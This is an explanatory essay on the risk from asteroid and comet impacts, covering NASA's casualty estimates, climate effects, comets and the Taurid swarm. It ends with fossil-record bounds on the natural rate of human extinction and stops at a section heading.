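A chance of impact treats a 1 km asteroid and a 9 km one alike. To compare the risk from different sizes, NASA's 2003 team divided asteroids into classes, each with twice the mass of the one below, and estimated the average number of deaths per year:

expected deaths per year = sum over all size classes of (f × u × k × N)

Here f is the expected number of impacts per year from that class, u is the share of the class still undiscovered, k is the share of humanity such an impact would kill, and N is the world's population. Setting u to 1 in every class gives the long-run average, as if astronomers had found nothing.

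For asteroids in the class around 2 km, which runs from 1.79 to 2.25 km, the team expected 0.000000177 impacts a year, or one every 5.6 million years. It assumed that each would kill 20% of a world population of 6 billion. Multiplying these figures gives 212 deaths a year, which differs from the team's 214 because of rounding. Counting only the 15.9% of the class that the team expected to be still undiscovered at the end of 2008 lowers the figure to 34.

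The least certain input is k. The team started from a study of how dust and other effects of an impact would disrupt the climate. In the central case, it assumed that the global effects of an impact would kill no one below the 1.6 km size class, 10% of humanity in that class, and 10 percentage points more in each larger class, up to 90% at 10 km. The low and high cases shift this scale by two classes, so that the same harm takes four times as much energy in the low case and a quarter as much in the high case.

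| Case | Smallest class that kills through global effects | Deaths per year with nothing found | Deaths per year expected after 2008 | Share of risk left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.5 km | 322 | 3 | 1% |
| Central | 1.6 km | 1,011 | 88 | 9% |
| High | 1 km | 3,065 | 695 | 23% |

The survey lowers the estimate in all three cases, but not by the same proportion. The high estimate is about 10 times the low one with nothing found and more than 200 times the low one after the survey, because surveys find the largest asteroids first. The team expected to have found everything wider than about 3 km by the end of 2008, but to be missing 16% of the 2 km class and 47% of the 1 km class. The catalogue therefore includes almost all the dangerous asteroids if only those of 2.5 km or more can kill through global effects, but it misses many if a 1 km asteroid can. About two-thirds of the 695 deaths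 in the high case come from the two smallest classes, which the central case treats as harmless to the global climate.

In absolute terms the uncertainty did shrink, from a gap of about 2,700 deaths a year to one of about 700.

The projections for 2008 were also deliberately cautious, because they assumed that one survey, LINEAR in New Mexico, would continue alone without improving. NASA estimated in its 2017 report that only about 4% of asteroids around 2 km across remained undiscovered. With that figure, the worked example gives about 9 deaths a year instead of 34.

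### Why the 2017 figures differ

Asteroid impacts can cause casualties through blast damage and giant waves as well as global effects. Counting all of these, the 2003 team's central estimate was that about 300 casualties a year would remain after 2008. Chapman's 2004 estimate was about 150. The NASA team of 2017 estimated about 180 for 2023, compared with roughly 2,500 if astronomers had found no asteroids.

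The totals of 300 and 180 measure different things, so the drop can't be attributed simply to fourteen more years of searching. More than half of the 300 came from waves, for which the team counted everyone living in the flooded area as a stand-in for property damage. It thought perhaps a tenth of them would die. Later research also showed that an asteroid exploding in the air passes very little of its energy to the sea. In the 2017 calculation, waves cause only about 3 deaths a year, even assuming no asteroids have been found.

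Between the two studies, the estimated toll from impacts with global effects rose from 1,011 deaths a year to 2,435, assuming no asteroids had been found. The toll from those still undiscovered rose from 88 to about 170, even though astronomers had by then found far more of the large asteroids. The 2017 team simulated nearly 60 million impacts, varying the asteroid's speed and density as well as its size. It found that some asteroids narrower than 1 km, which are far more numerous than larger ones, carry enough energy to affect the whole world. Because this change in the model more than doubled the long-run toll, the exact numbers deserve little weight. Both teams nevertheless found that, in their central estimates, surveys remove more than 90% of the expected deaths from global effects.

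The average toll also understates how much the surveys have lowered the estimated risk from the worst impacts. The 2017 team estimated that the chance of an impact killing at least 10,000 people was about the same with the catalogue as without it, because small asteroids cause most such disasters and few of them are in the catalogue. The team also estimated the death toll that an impact has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching in any year. The catalogue cut that estimate by a factor of more than 100, compared with a factor of more than 10 for the average toll. The reduction in the worst cases matters most for the risk that civilisation collapses.

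### An asteroid that might hit

All these calculations assume that an asteroid adds no risk once astronomers have found it. For large asteroids this is very nearly true. Eleven years after NASA adopted the Spaceguard goal, Scientific American reported that only two of the known kilometre-sized objects had any chance of hitting in the next century. The more dangerous, 2009 CR2, had a 1 in 116 million chance. That is about a thousandth of the risk from the large asteroids that astronomers still haven't found.

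Ruling out an impact by a newly discovered asteroid can take weeks or months, and the estimated chance may rise first. Astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, which is about 60 m wide, in late December 2024. Early calculations showed it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. NASA's estimate of the chance passed 1% in late January 2025 and reached 3.1% on 18 February. Within a week, the estimate was below 1 in 10,000, and astronomers soon ruled out an impact.

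The estimated risk rose because the range of possible orbits was shrinking, as it does for any newly found asteroid, not because the asteroid was getting more dangerous. If the possible positions on the day of the close approach form a line 1.3 million km long, all equally likely, the Earth, about 13,000 km wide, covers 1% of it, so the chance of impact is 1%. If the line shrinks to 430,000 km with the Earth still on it, the chance rises to 3%. If it then shrinks so that the Earth is no longer on it, the chance falls to zero.

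If the calculation is sound, only about one in 33 asteroids with an estimated 3% chance of impact will hit. The next observations will therefore probably push the estimate towards zero, although people who have watched it climb from 1% to 3% may expect it to keep climbing. The same reasoning applied to the survey as a whole, which was likely to bring good news but had a small chance of bringing very bad news.

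An impact by 2024 YR4 could have devastated a city, but the asteroid was far too small to threaten civilisation. The estimated probability of impact could rise and fall in the same way for a kilometre-sized asteroid, and the residual risk would then depend mostly on that asteroid until astronomers had determined its orbit precisely.

### How long the all-clear lasts

The usual impact checks cover only the next hundred years or so. In 2023, researchers from the University of Colorado Boulder and NASA studied the kilometre-sized asteroids over the next thousand years. They couldn't predict each asteroid's position that far ahead, but its orbit changes slowly and can be predicted for longer, so they calculated how close that orbit would come to the Earth's. An asteroid can't hit if the two orbits stay well apart, wherever it is along its own. If the orbits come very close, it can hit only if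 it and the Earth reach the same place at the same time.

This method ruled out impacts by most of the asteroids for much longer than a century. Behind the Black's *Astronomers think they have completed the census of Near Earth asteroids* quotes the researchers' press release, which lists at least 20 that astronomers may want to study further to make sure they pose no threat in the next thousand years. The chance that any of them will hit is extremely low over that period and almost zero in the coming century. Astronomers have plenty of time to make further observations, which can rule out impacts by these asteroids for longer.

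Over much longer periods, the catalogue goes out of date because new asteroids replace old ones. The National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) says that new objects move into near-Earth space from farther out over hundreds of thousands to millions of years. According to Chapman, a near-Earth asteroid typically lasts a few million years before it falls into the Sun, hits a planet or leaves the solar system. If there are always about 940 large ones and each lasts about 3 million years, a new one must arrive roughly every 3,000 years.

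That is too slow to matter for the next century. There is about a 3% chance that a new large asteroid will arrive in that time, and its chance of hitting the Earth before the century ends would be tiny. But after a few million years, other asteroids will have replaced most of those in today's catalogue. Unless somebody is still updating the catalogue, the risk will be back to about 1 in 6,000 per century.

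## Impacts large enough to threaten extinction, and the comets that surveys miss

NASA's 2003 team estimated that the blast from an asteroid 10 km wide would flatten everything within about 2,150 km, an area covering less than 3% of the Earth's surface. To threaten humanity as a whole, the impact would also have to kill people on the other side of the world, which it could do by blocking sunlight.

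The impact crushes and vaporises rock, and a plume of hot debris rises above the atmosphere and spreads around the globe. The larger pieces fall back as shooting stars and can start fires over huge areas. Three kinds of fine particle stay up: rock dust, soot from fires and burnt oil-bearing rock, and droplets of sulphuric acid from vaporised sulphur-rich rock. Particles like these last for days or weeks low in the atmosphere, but in the stratosphere, above the rain, they can last for years and cause an impact winter, a cold, dry, dark period whose victims would mostly starve.

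Chapman argues that impacts are deadlier than any other natural cause of mass extinction because they do many kinds of damage at once, and do it quickly. Worldwide effects begin within hours, which leaves species no time to migrate or adapt.

### How large an impact has to be

Toon, Zahnle and colleagues worked out how an impact's effects grow with its energy in *Environmental perturbations caused by the impacts of asteroids and comets* (1997). They give the energy in megatons. One megaton is the energy released by a million tons of TNT, and the largest nuclear bomb ever tested released about 50 megatons.

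| Energy in megatons | Width of asteroid | Average interval | Main effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 10,000 | up to 650 m | up to 60,000 years | Blast, fires and earthquakes across an area the size of an ordinary natural disaster; waves that flood coasts around a whole ocean |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | up to 1.4 km | up to 300,000 years | Water vapour and ozone loss on a global scale |
| 100,000 to 1 million | up to 3 km | up to 2 million years | Enough dust, soot and sulphate to change the climate |
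| 1 million to 10 million | up to 6.5 km | up to 15 million years | Too dark for photosynthesis |
| Over 10 million | over 6.5 km | over 15 million years | Fires worldwide; possibly too dark to see |

Toon and colleagues treat 100,000 megatons as the lowest energy at which damage from an impact might exceed anything in human history. In 2010 the National Academies' best estimate was that an asteroid would have to be at least 3 km wide to cause a global catastrophe. That width is at the upper end of the range where Toon and colleagues expect impacts to start changing the climate.

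*Climatic and ecological responses to Bennu-type asteroid collisions* (Dai and Timmermann, 2025) simulated the dust from a much smaller asteroid, about 500 m wide, and found severe effects. Bennu, which is about that size, has a 1 in 2,700 chance of hitting the Earth in 2182. With 400 million tonnes of dust in the stratosphere, the average temperature fell by up to 4°C, rainfall by 15% and plant growth on land by 36%. Most of the dust was gone after two years. With 100 million tonnes, the cooling was 1.6°C.

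But the amount of dust was an assumption, and the higher figure looks like an overestimate. A stony asteroid of that width weighs about 160 million tonnes, so to reach that figure the impact would have to lift two and a half times the asteroid's mass into the stratosphere as very fine dust. The impact would release around 8,000 megatons of energy, and Toon and colleagues expect that even one ten times as energetic would raise too little dust to do major harm. If they are wrong, asteroids well below the Spaceguard size could ruin harvests around the world.

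### What Chicxulub did to the climate

The impact that killed the dinosaurs released about 100 million megatons of energy and wiped out roughly three-quarters of all species. Researchers agree that a severe winter followed, but their estimates of the cooling differ widely. Two climate models used the same 1998 calculation of how much sulphur the impact released, yet one gave a cooling of 2 to 8°C and the later one 27 to 30°C. Two more recent models used a higher figure, 325 billion tonnes of sulphur. One gave a cooling of 14°C over the first four years, and the other 24°C over the first year and a half.

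All these sulphur figures came from simulating the impact, which requires guesses about its angle and the rock underneath. Rodiouchkina, Goderis and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced contribution of sulfur to the mass extinction*, instead measured the sulphur that fell back to the ground. They studied sediments around the world from the time of the impact, and could tell the impact's sulphur from local sulphur because the rock at the impact site has a distinctive ratio of sulphur isotopes. They estimated that the impact released 67 billion tonnes of sulphur, give or take 39 billion, about a fifth of the figure in the recent models.

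With less sulphur, the winter would have been milder. It may still have been very dark, because in one of those models dust did more than sulphur to stop photosynthesis. How long the dust stayed up is also uncertain. Dai and Timmermann cite a simulation of Chicxulub in which 99% of the dust fell out within three months. In their own simulation of a far smaller impact, nearly 90% was still in the air after almost a year. Dense dust clumps together and falls faster, so a larger impact doesn't cause a proportionally longer winter, and models that leave out the clumping may overestimate how long the winter lasts.

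The damage may also depend on where the asteroid lands. *Site of asteroid impact changed the history of life on Earth* (2017) attributes the mass extinction mainly to soot from oil-bearing rock. Such rock is rare, so the study estimates that an asteroid of this size landing at a random site would have only about a 13% chance of causing a mass extinction. If dust was the main cause instead, the site would matter much less, since an impact on any kind of rock makes dust.

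The effects of an impact also depend on the climate beforehand. *Impact-induced initiation of Snowball Earth* (2024) tested whether an impact like Chicxulub could freeze the whole planet. In the model, the planet froze over if the impact came during the last ice age, but not in the preindustrial climate, which was about 7°C warmer. Humanity would be very unlikely to face a global freeze like this today.

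### Whether anyone would survive

An impact could wipe out three-quarters of all species without wiping out humans. Even the 90% death toll that NASA's 2003 team assumed for a 10 km asteroid would leave about 800 million of today's population alive. But nobody derived that percentage from evidence. NASA's 2017 team used the same model, which Mathias (2019) describes in a presentation as based entirely on assumptions and not tied to any specific physics.

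Humans have some advantages over dinosaurs. They live on every continent and on thousands of islands, so some would be far from the impact and in places with a mild climate. They also store food, and a stock that would feed 8 billion people for four months would feed 80 million for more than thirty years, if it didn't spoil and they could keep control of it. They can also produce some food without sunlight, by growing certain bacteria on hydrogen or by synthesizing sugar. Baum and Denkenberger (2015) argue that a more resilient food supply could greatly reduce the risk of global catastrophe, though they warn against spending so much on it that too little is left for prevention.

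*Humanity extinction by asteroid impact* (Salotti, 2022) concludes that a 10 km asteroid would leave safe places on Earth, and sets the threshold for extinction at about 100 km. An object that large would fill the air with hot rock vapour, boil away the top 200 m of the oceans and sterilise the surface. Only people in sealed shelters could survive. They would need power, air, water, food and spare parts for decades or longer, and a failure in any of these could kill them. Salotti thinks extinction would be very likely even with shelters, but not certain.

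At the same speed and density, a 100 km object carries a thousand times the energy of a 10 km one. Salotti chose a size that would leave nowhere safe, which is probably well above the smallest size that could kill everyone. A 30 km object might be enough, but nobody has shown whether it would be.

The social effects are even harder to predict than the physical ones. Chapman considers an asteroid 2 to 3 km wide, with about a hundredth of the energy of the Chicxulub impact. The world would lose most of a year's harvest, and billions might die as economies and governments collapsed. People could store food and evacuate the area around the impact if they had years of warning. If the asteroid struck without warning, the outcome would depend on how much food was already stored and whether countries shared it.

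In *Uncertain human consequences in asteroid risk analysis and the global catastrophe threshold*, Baum (2018) found that the research deals mainly with the physics and the environment, although researchers admit that the human consequences are a major unknown. Baum doubts that impacts become global catastrophes at any fixed size, because the same loss of sunlight might be bearable in peacetime with ample food stores but disastrous during a world war. To be safe, Baum proposes that governments act as if asteroids wider than 100 m could have dangerous global effects. Baum also argues that a catastrophe with survivors may deserve nearly as much attention as extinction, because nobody knows what would happen to the survivors.

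This is a good reason to distrust precise death tolls, but weaker evidence that small asteroids threaten civilisation. A 100 m asteroid carries about 60 megatons of energy, less than a thousandth of the level at which Toon and colleagues think damage could exceed historical experience. Baum's figure is a safety margin for policy and is little guide to how likely a catastrophe is.

### Comets that arrive without much warning

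Near-Earth asteroids return every few years, but a long-period comet may last have visited the inner solar system before telescopes, or even humans, existed. It spends nearly all its time far beyond the planets, where it is too faint to see and searches near the Earth cannot find it.

Astronomers usually discover these comets only once they are closer than Jupiter. From there, a comet takes about nine months to reach the Earth's orbit. In 2003, NASA's team calculated that a bare nucleus 1 km wide at Jupiter's distance would be far too faint for the search telescopes of the time. The Rubin Observatory might just detect one. Very large comets are visible from farther away, but Salotti estimates that they would give no more than about six years' warning, even with a special effort. *Long Term Shelters to Avoid Humanity Extinction* (Salotti, 2023) gives a figure of less than ten years.

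Salotti considers that too short to deflect a comet 100 km wide or to settle another planet, which leaves shelters as the only option. Smaller comets may be easier to stop. According to Scientific American's *Will Humans Ever Go Extinct?*, the physicists Philip Lubin and Alexander Cohen calculated that six months' warning would be enough to break up an object the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs. This would take an arsenal of nuclear devices that can bore into the object before exploding, and rockets ready to launch them.

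A long-period comet strikes the Earth at about 55 km per second on average, compared with 23 for an asteroid, so each tonne of comet carries nearly six times the energy. But comets are less dense because they are mostly ice and full of gaps. With the densities that NASA's team assumed, a comet carries only about 30% more energy than an asteroid of the same width.

The team estimated that long-period comets make up about 1% of the total threat from impacts. As a check, it counted the objects that had passed near the Earth, within a tenth of the Earth's distance from the Sun. Between 1900 and 2002, 155 known asteroids came that close, but only two long-period comets did. For an earlier estimate of 11% to be right, more than 400 of these comets would have to cross the Earth's orbit every year, and astronomers see fewer than four.

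Surveys might miss old comets that have lost their ice and gone dark. But it is more likely that most comets fall apart, because if most went dark instead, surveys should have found about a hundred times more dark ones than they had.

### How 1% of the threat can be most of the worst impacts

According to the NASA report that gives the 1% figure, it is also possible, "perhaps even likely", that long-period comets cause most of the impacts large enough for a mass extinction. Both claims can be true because the 1% figure covers impacts of every size, and most of the expected deaths come from asteroids a few kilometres wide or smaller, which vastly outnumber comets. There are very few larger asteroids, and astronomers have found nearly all of them.

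The team estimated that about three long-period comets cross the Earth's orbit each year, and that each has a 1 in 450 million chance of hitting. It put the number wider than D km at 5.6 × D^(−1.83) a year, so one wider than 10 km crosses roughly every twelve years. The table compares the odds per century under these assumptions with Ord's figures for asteroids.

| Width | Asteroids, average century | Asteroids still missing, next century | Long-period comets |
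|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 km | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 120,000 | 1 in 1.6 million |
| Over 10 km | 1 in 1.5 million | 1 in 150 million | 1 in 55 million |

In an average century, comets account for less than 1% of impacts by objects 1 to 10 km across and about 3% of impacts by larger objects. Once the known asteroids are ruled out, comets account for about 7% of the remaining risk from objects 1 to 10 km across and nearly three-quarters of the remaining risk from larger ones.

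On these figures, asteroids still cause most of the largest impacts in the long run, which doesn't fit the team's remark. But the asteroid figure is probably too high, because it was calculated as if the four known near-Earth asteroids wider than 10 km were average ones, and none of them currently crosses the Earth's orbit.

The comet figures could also be too high. Newer survey results that Salotti uses imply that only about one comet wider than 1 km crosses the Earth's orbit each year, a third of NASA's number, and that large ones are much rarer than NASA's formula suggests. If so, comets might not account for most of the remaining risk, even from objects wider than 10 km.

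Salotti estimates that one or two comets 100 km wide are on orbits that cross the Earth's. With a typical orbital period of 165,000 years and a 1 in 400 million chance of a hit on each visit, the risk of an impact is about 1 in 450 billion per century. Salotti warns that this could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. Extending NASA's formula to comets of this size, well beyond the range it was meant for, gives about 1 in 4 billion.

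These numbers put rough limits on the risk of extinction. If only a 100 km comet could kill everyone, the risk for the coming century would be between 1 in 450 billion and 1 in 4 billion. If any impact by an object over 10 km across caused extinction, comets and undiscovered asteroids together would make the risk about 1 in 40 million. If any impact by an object over 1 km across led to a collapse from which humanity never recovered, the existential risk would be about 1 in 110,000. Hardly anyone who studies impacts believes the threshold is that low.

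The risk would be much higher only if asteroids a few hundred metres across, which hit far more often than larger ones, could also destroy humanity. The physical effects of such an impact are probably too small for that, so people would have to do most of the damage themselves, for instance by mistaking the explosion for a nuclear attack and retaliating.

### Giant comets and the Taurid swarm

Average impact rates can be misleading if impacts come in bursts. A star passing close to the Sun could disturb the distant cloud that long-period comets come from and send many more of them inwards. Salotti cites an estimate that this happens about every 46 million years and multiplies the number of new comets by ten for a few million years. There is no sign that such a comet shower is under way, and one would take far longer than a century to develop.

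The astronomers Bill Napier, David Asher and their colleagues worry about a different kind of burst, caused by Centaurs, icy bodies that move among the giant planets on unstable orbits. Some are more than 100 km wide. In 2015 they argued that the planets' gravity throws a giant Centaur onto an orbit crossing the Earth's about once every 40,000 to 100,000 years, where it would break up over thousands of years. A comet 100 km wide contains as much material as a million comets 1 km wide, while there are fewer than a thousand near-Earth asteroids of the smaller size. The Earth would pass through the debris repeatedly, and dust could dim the Sun even if no large piece hit. On this view, we are counting near-Earth objects during a quiet period, so the count understates the long-run danger.

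Their main example is the Taurid Complex, a broad stream of debris that includes Comet Encke and causes meteor showers every autumn. They think it is the remains of a giant comet that broke up within the last few tens of thousands of years. Jupiter's gravity keeps part of the stream bunched together in what astronomers call the Taurid swarm, and Earth passes close to it every few years. If the swarm contained many large fragments, the risk of impact would rise sharply at those times.

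The Earth came close to the swarm in October 2022, and astronomers searched it with the Zwicky Transient Facility, a wide-angle telescope in California. They found no asteroids. The original search had already shown that the swarm holds at most 9 to 14 objects wider than about 100 m. In *Small Near-Earth Objects in the Taurid Resonant Swarm*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) used simulated asteroids to work out how many smaller objects the telescope could have missed. They found that the swarm could contain up to about 100 objects the size of the Tunguska object and 1,000 the size of the one that exploded over Chelyabinsk. Even with that many, the swarm would send an object of Chelyabinsk size or larger into the Earth less than once in 4 million years.

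These limits assume that the asteroids follow the same orbits as the much smaller pieces that astronomers see burning up as fireballs. Ye and colleagues warn that nobody has confirmed this, and asteroids on different orbits could have been outside the area the telescope searched. Better chances to find them will come in 2032 and 2036, when the Earth passes near the centre of the swarm. By Ye and colleagues' measure, the Rubin Observatory will be 28 times as effective as the 2022 search.

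The new limits apply to objects about 10 to 250 m wide, which are too small to threaten humanity's survival. The general catalogue of near-Earth objects is better evidence about kilometre-sized fragments. Surveys detect near-Earth objects of any origin, so they should have found most large Taurids by now. The largest object that Ye and colleagues consider a likely member of the swarm, 2005 TF50, is only about 500 m wide if it is as dark as Comet Encke.

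None of this tests the claim that giant comets arrive in bursts, because the swarm could be nearly harmless today and still be the remnant of something that was once very dangerous. But the claim makes little difference to the risk over the coming century. If a giant comet moves onto an Earth-crossing orbit once every 40,000 to 100,000 years, the chance of one doing so in the next hundred years is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 400. The comet would then probably circle the Sun many times before it or any large piece of it hit the Earth, if either ever did. Napier and Asher's argument is a much better reason to doubt risk estimates for the next hundred thousand years than those for the next century.

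### Visitors from other stars

A few objects come from outside the solar system. Astronomers had confirmed three by the end of 2025: 'Oumuamua in 2017, Borisov in 2019 and 3I/ATLAS in 2025. Like long-period comets, they arrive with little warning, and they move even faster. Estimates of how common they are, based on the first discovery, suggest that one the size of 'Oumuamua, about 100 m, would hit the Earth every 50 to 100 million years. Asteroids of similar size hit thousands of times more often.

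Interstellar objects large enough to cause a mass extinction should be rarer still, but only three interstellar objects of any size are known, so nobody can say how much rarer. Salotti expects the threat to be very low, and adds that we know almost nothing about it.

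## What the fossil record implies about the natural rate of human extinction

We can estimate the chance that nature will wipe us out by adding up the risks from known hazards, but the total will be too low if the list is incomplete. Several hazards were discovered only recently. Gamma-ray bursts, for example, were unknown until the Cold War, when American satellites built to detect nuclear tests kept picking up flashes of gamma rays that turned out to come from violent events in other galaxies. A burst close enough to the Earth could be deadly. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord sees no particular sign that we are running out of hazards to discover.

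We can use how long humans have survived to estimate a limit on the total natural extinction risk, including the risk from hazards nobody has thought of. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 2,000 centuries. If all natural causes together had a 1% chance of killing everyone in each century, the chance of lasting this long would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about 1 in 500 million. The total natural risk is therefore very unlikely to be as high as 1% per century.

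### From the Berlin Wall to the human species

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott made an early attempt to predict our future from our age. In *A grim reckoning*, Gott (1997) traces the idea to his visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the wall was eight years old. The timing of his visit wasn't special, so there was a 50% chance that the visit fell in the middle half of the wall's life. In that case, the wall would stand for another third to three times its current age, or 2 years and 8 months to 24 years. It came down 20 years after his visit.

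Gott published the method in *Nature* in 1993, using a 95% confidence level instead of 50%. If something is only 2.5% of the way through its life, its remaining life is 39 times as long as its past. If it is 97.5% of the way through, its remaining life is one thirty-ninth as long as its past. For a species 200,000 years old, the method therefore gives a 95% range of 5,100 to 7.8 million more years.

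By the same reasoning, if we are at a random point in our species' lifetime, the chance that it goes extinct within the next *s* years is *s* ÷ (*t* + *s*), where *t* is its present age. Taking that age as 200,000 years, the chance for the next century is 100 ÷ 200,100, or about 1 in 2,000.

The physicist Carlton Caves (2000) found some truth in Gott's rule for predicting how long things will last, but denied that it applies to everything, because we often know more about a thing than its age. Gott agrees that guests at a wedding can't use the rule to predict how long the marriage will last, since they came specifically to see it begin. The rule also can't separate natural extinction risks from human-made ones, because it covers every way our species could end, including nuclear war.

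In a talk in Cambridge in April 2015, Ord used the survival record to estimate extinction risk from natural causes alone. The abstract of Ord (2015), *Will We Cause Our Own Extinction?*, puts the total natural risk below 1% per century, and probably below 0.1%.

### Deriving the limit

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) worked out the mathematics in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. The background extinction rate, *m*, is the yearly chance that a species dies out from natural causes. They assume this rate is constant, so a species is no more likely to die out when it is old than when it is young. Fossil studies of many kinds of animal suggest this is a good approximation.

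The chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *m*) to the power of *t*. When *m* is small, this is almost exactly

chance of surviving *t* years = e^(−*mt*)

where e is about 2.718. At a rate of 1 in a million per year, a species has an 82% chance of surviving 200,000 years. At 1 in 200,000 the chance is 37%, and at 1 in 20,000 it is about 1 in 22,000. We did survive, so the last of these rates is hard to believe.

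To turn this into a limit, we have to decide how unlikely our survival must be before we reject a rate. If we reject any rate that gives less than a 10% chance of surviving 200,000 years, the highest rate left satisfies e^(−200,000*m*) = 0.1. Taking natural logarithms gives *m* = 2.303 ÷ 200,000 = 0.0000115, or 1 in 87,000 per year. We could much more cautiously reject only rates that give a chance below one in a million. Then *m* = 13.8 ÷ 200,000 = 0.000069, or about 1 in 14,500 per year, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues round to 1 in 14,000.

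The 10% cut-off gives a limit of about 1 in 870 (0.115%) per century, and the one-in-a-million cut-off gives about 1 in 145 (0.69%). These are close to the figures in Ord's talk.

Strictly speaking, the cut-offs are relative likelihoods. A rate's relative likelihood is the probability of the evidence at that rate, divided by its probability at the rate that predicts it best. The best-predicting rate here is the lowest one the researchers considered, 1 in 100 million per year, which gives a 99.8% chance of surviving 200,000 years. Because dividing by 99.8% changes so little, a rate's relative likelihood is almost the same as the chance of surviving that long at that rate.

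In the 2020 interview, Ord says that 2,000 centuries of survival show that the natural risk is below about 1 in 2,000 per century. That is too strong if it means higher rates can be ruled out. At exactly 1 in 2,000 per century, a species has a 37% chance of lasting 2,000 centuries, so our survival would not be surprising. The 1 in 2,000 figure is better treated as a rough estimate, like the one from Gott's rule, and 1 in 870 as an upper limit.

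The method works even if the rate varied, but the limit then applies to the average over the whole period. The survival record is therefore a poor guide to short dangerous spells. A thousand years at ten times the 1 in 87,000 rate would carry only about an 11% chance of extinction, so our ancestors could easily have lived through several such periods without our being able to detect them from this calculation. If natural dangers come in bursts, as Napier and Asher believe giant comets do, we can't tell from the limit on the average whether we are in a burst now.

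### When to start counting

Doubling the length of time we have survived halves the upper limit on the extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated limits for four starting points. The table gives their rates as odds, and also converts the rates at the 10% cut-off to odds per century.

| Starting point | Years survived | Yearly limit, 10% cut-off | Yearly limit, 1% cut-off | Yearly limit, one-in-a-million cut-off | Limit per century, 10% cut-off |
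|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 43,000 | 1 in 14,500 | 1 in 870 |
| Modern human fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 68,000 | 1 in 22,800 | 1 in 1,370 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 128,000 | 1 in 42,600 | 1 in 2,550 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 434,000 | 1 in 145,000 | 1 in 8,700 |

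The 200,000-year figure now looks cautious. It was based on the Omo I fossil, which researchers then dated to about 195,000 years ago. A layer of volcanic ash lies above the fossil, but its grains are too fine to date directly. In *Age of the oldest known Homo sapiens from eastern Africa*, Vidal, Lane and colleagues (2022) matched the ash chemically to an eruption of the Shala volcano, about 350 km away, and dated crystals from the deposits there. The eruption happened 233,000 ± 22,000 years ago, and the fossil must be older. Using 233,000 years lowers the 10% limit to about 1 in 100,000 per year. The Moroccan fossils would lower it further, but their braincases may be more primitive than ours, so it is less clear that they should be included.

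Researchers are also revising the earlier dates. The Natural History Museum's *Origin of our species lineage pushed back by half a million years* describes an analysis that dates the split between our lineage and the Neanderthals' to more than a million years ago. A Cambridge scientist quoted in The Washington Post's *New look at ancient skull challenges timeline of human evolution* objects that the proposed family tree conflicts with the best genetic evidence. For the genus, 2 million years is a low estimate. Boston University's *Joshua Robinson co-author on a Nature article* (2025) reports *Homo* fossils from Ethiopia that are 2.59 and 2.78 million years old. Using the older date would give a limit of about 1 in 1.2 million per year.

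Using the genus instead of the species changes the limit by a factor of ten, far more than any of these revisions does.

### Species or genus

The genus *Homo* has survived for at least 2 million years, but most of its species, including *Homo habilis*, *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals, have died out.

A genus lasts as long as any of its species does. If a genus has three species, and each independently has a 50% chance of dying out in the next 500,000 years, the chance that all three die out is only 12.5%. Looking only at the genus would therefore underestimate the danger to a single species, such as humanity today.

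The line of ancestors that leads to us survived the whole 2 million years, but that is a poor basis for a limit on extinction risk, because tracing a line backwards from a survivor leaves out all the similar lines that ended. Every living thing has an unbroken line of ancestors going back to the beginning of life, more than 3 billion years ago. Starting the count there would give a limit of less than 1 in a billion per year for humans, and the same limit for any endangered species.

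Counting those as well gives a rough estimate of how fast human species died out. Van Holstein and Foley (2024), in *Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins*, list when each species appeared and disappeared. By the conventional fossil dates, the six species of *Homo* with dates in their list existed for a combined total of about 3.4 million years, and five of them went extinct, which gives one extinction per 680,000 years. But fossils seldom include the first and last members of a species, so van Holstein and Foley also estimated the true dates from how often fossils survive. With these dates, the species lasted longer and the rate falls to about one extinction per 1.3 to 1.5 million years.

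Per century, these rates come to between 1 in 7,000 and 1 in 15,000. The 10% limit based on the genus is 1 in 8,700. On the conventional dates, the highest of these rates is slightly above that limit, so the limit isn't dependable for a single species.

Data on hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees, support the same conclusion. *Temporal ranges and ancestry in the hominin fossil record* (Robinson, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) gives an average species lifespan of 500,000 years. The average rises to 620,000 years after merging species that many researchers doubt are distinct, and to 970,000 after also allowing for dating errors. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find their result consistent with the last two figures, which they mistakenly call medians. If the extinction rate is constant, the average lifespan is 1 divided by the rate,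 so 620,000 years means a rate of 1 in 620,000 per year. This is well below the 200,000-year limit of 1 in 87,000, but above the genus limit of 1 in 870,000.

The danger to our species may be lower than the deaths of other human species suggest, though. A species can disappear from the fossil record by evolving into another one, without its population dying out. Our own ancestors probably drove some of the others to extinction, but no other human species is left to replace us. Van Holstein and Foley suggest that a more inventive species may have replaced several rivals at once, although they can't rule out a change in climate as the cause.

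For sudden worldwide disasters, the survival record of the genus is a better guide than that of our species. An impact that darkens the whole sky threatens every human species at once, so having several of them gives much less protection. Asteroids wider than 1 km hit Earth once every 600,000 years on average, so the genus has probably lived through about three such impacts. If every one killed all humans, the genus would have had about a 4% chance of lasting 2 million years, while our species would still have had a 72% chance of lasting 200,000. The survival of the genus is therefore fairly good evidence that impacts of this size don't usually wipe out humanity, but the survival of our species is hardly any evidence about them.

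### Other mammals and mass extinctions

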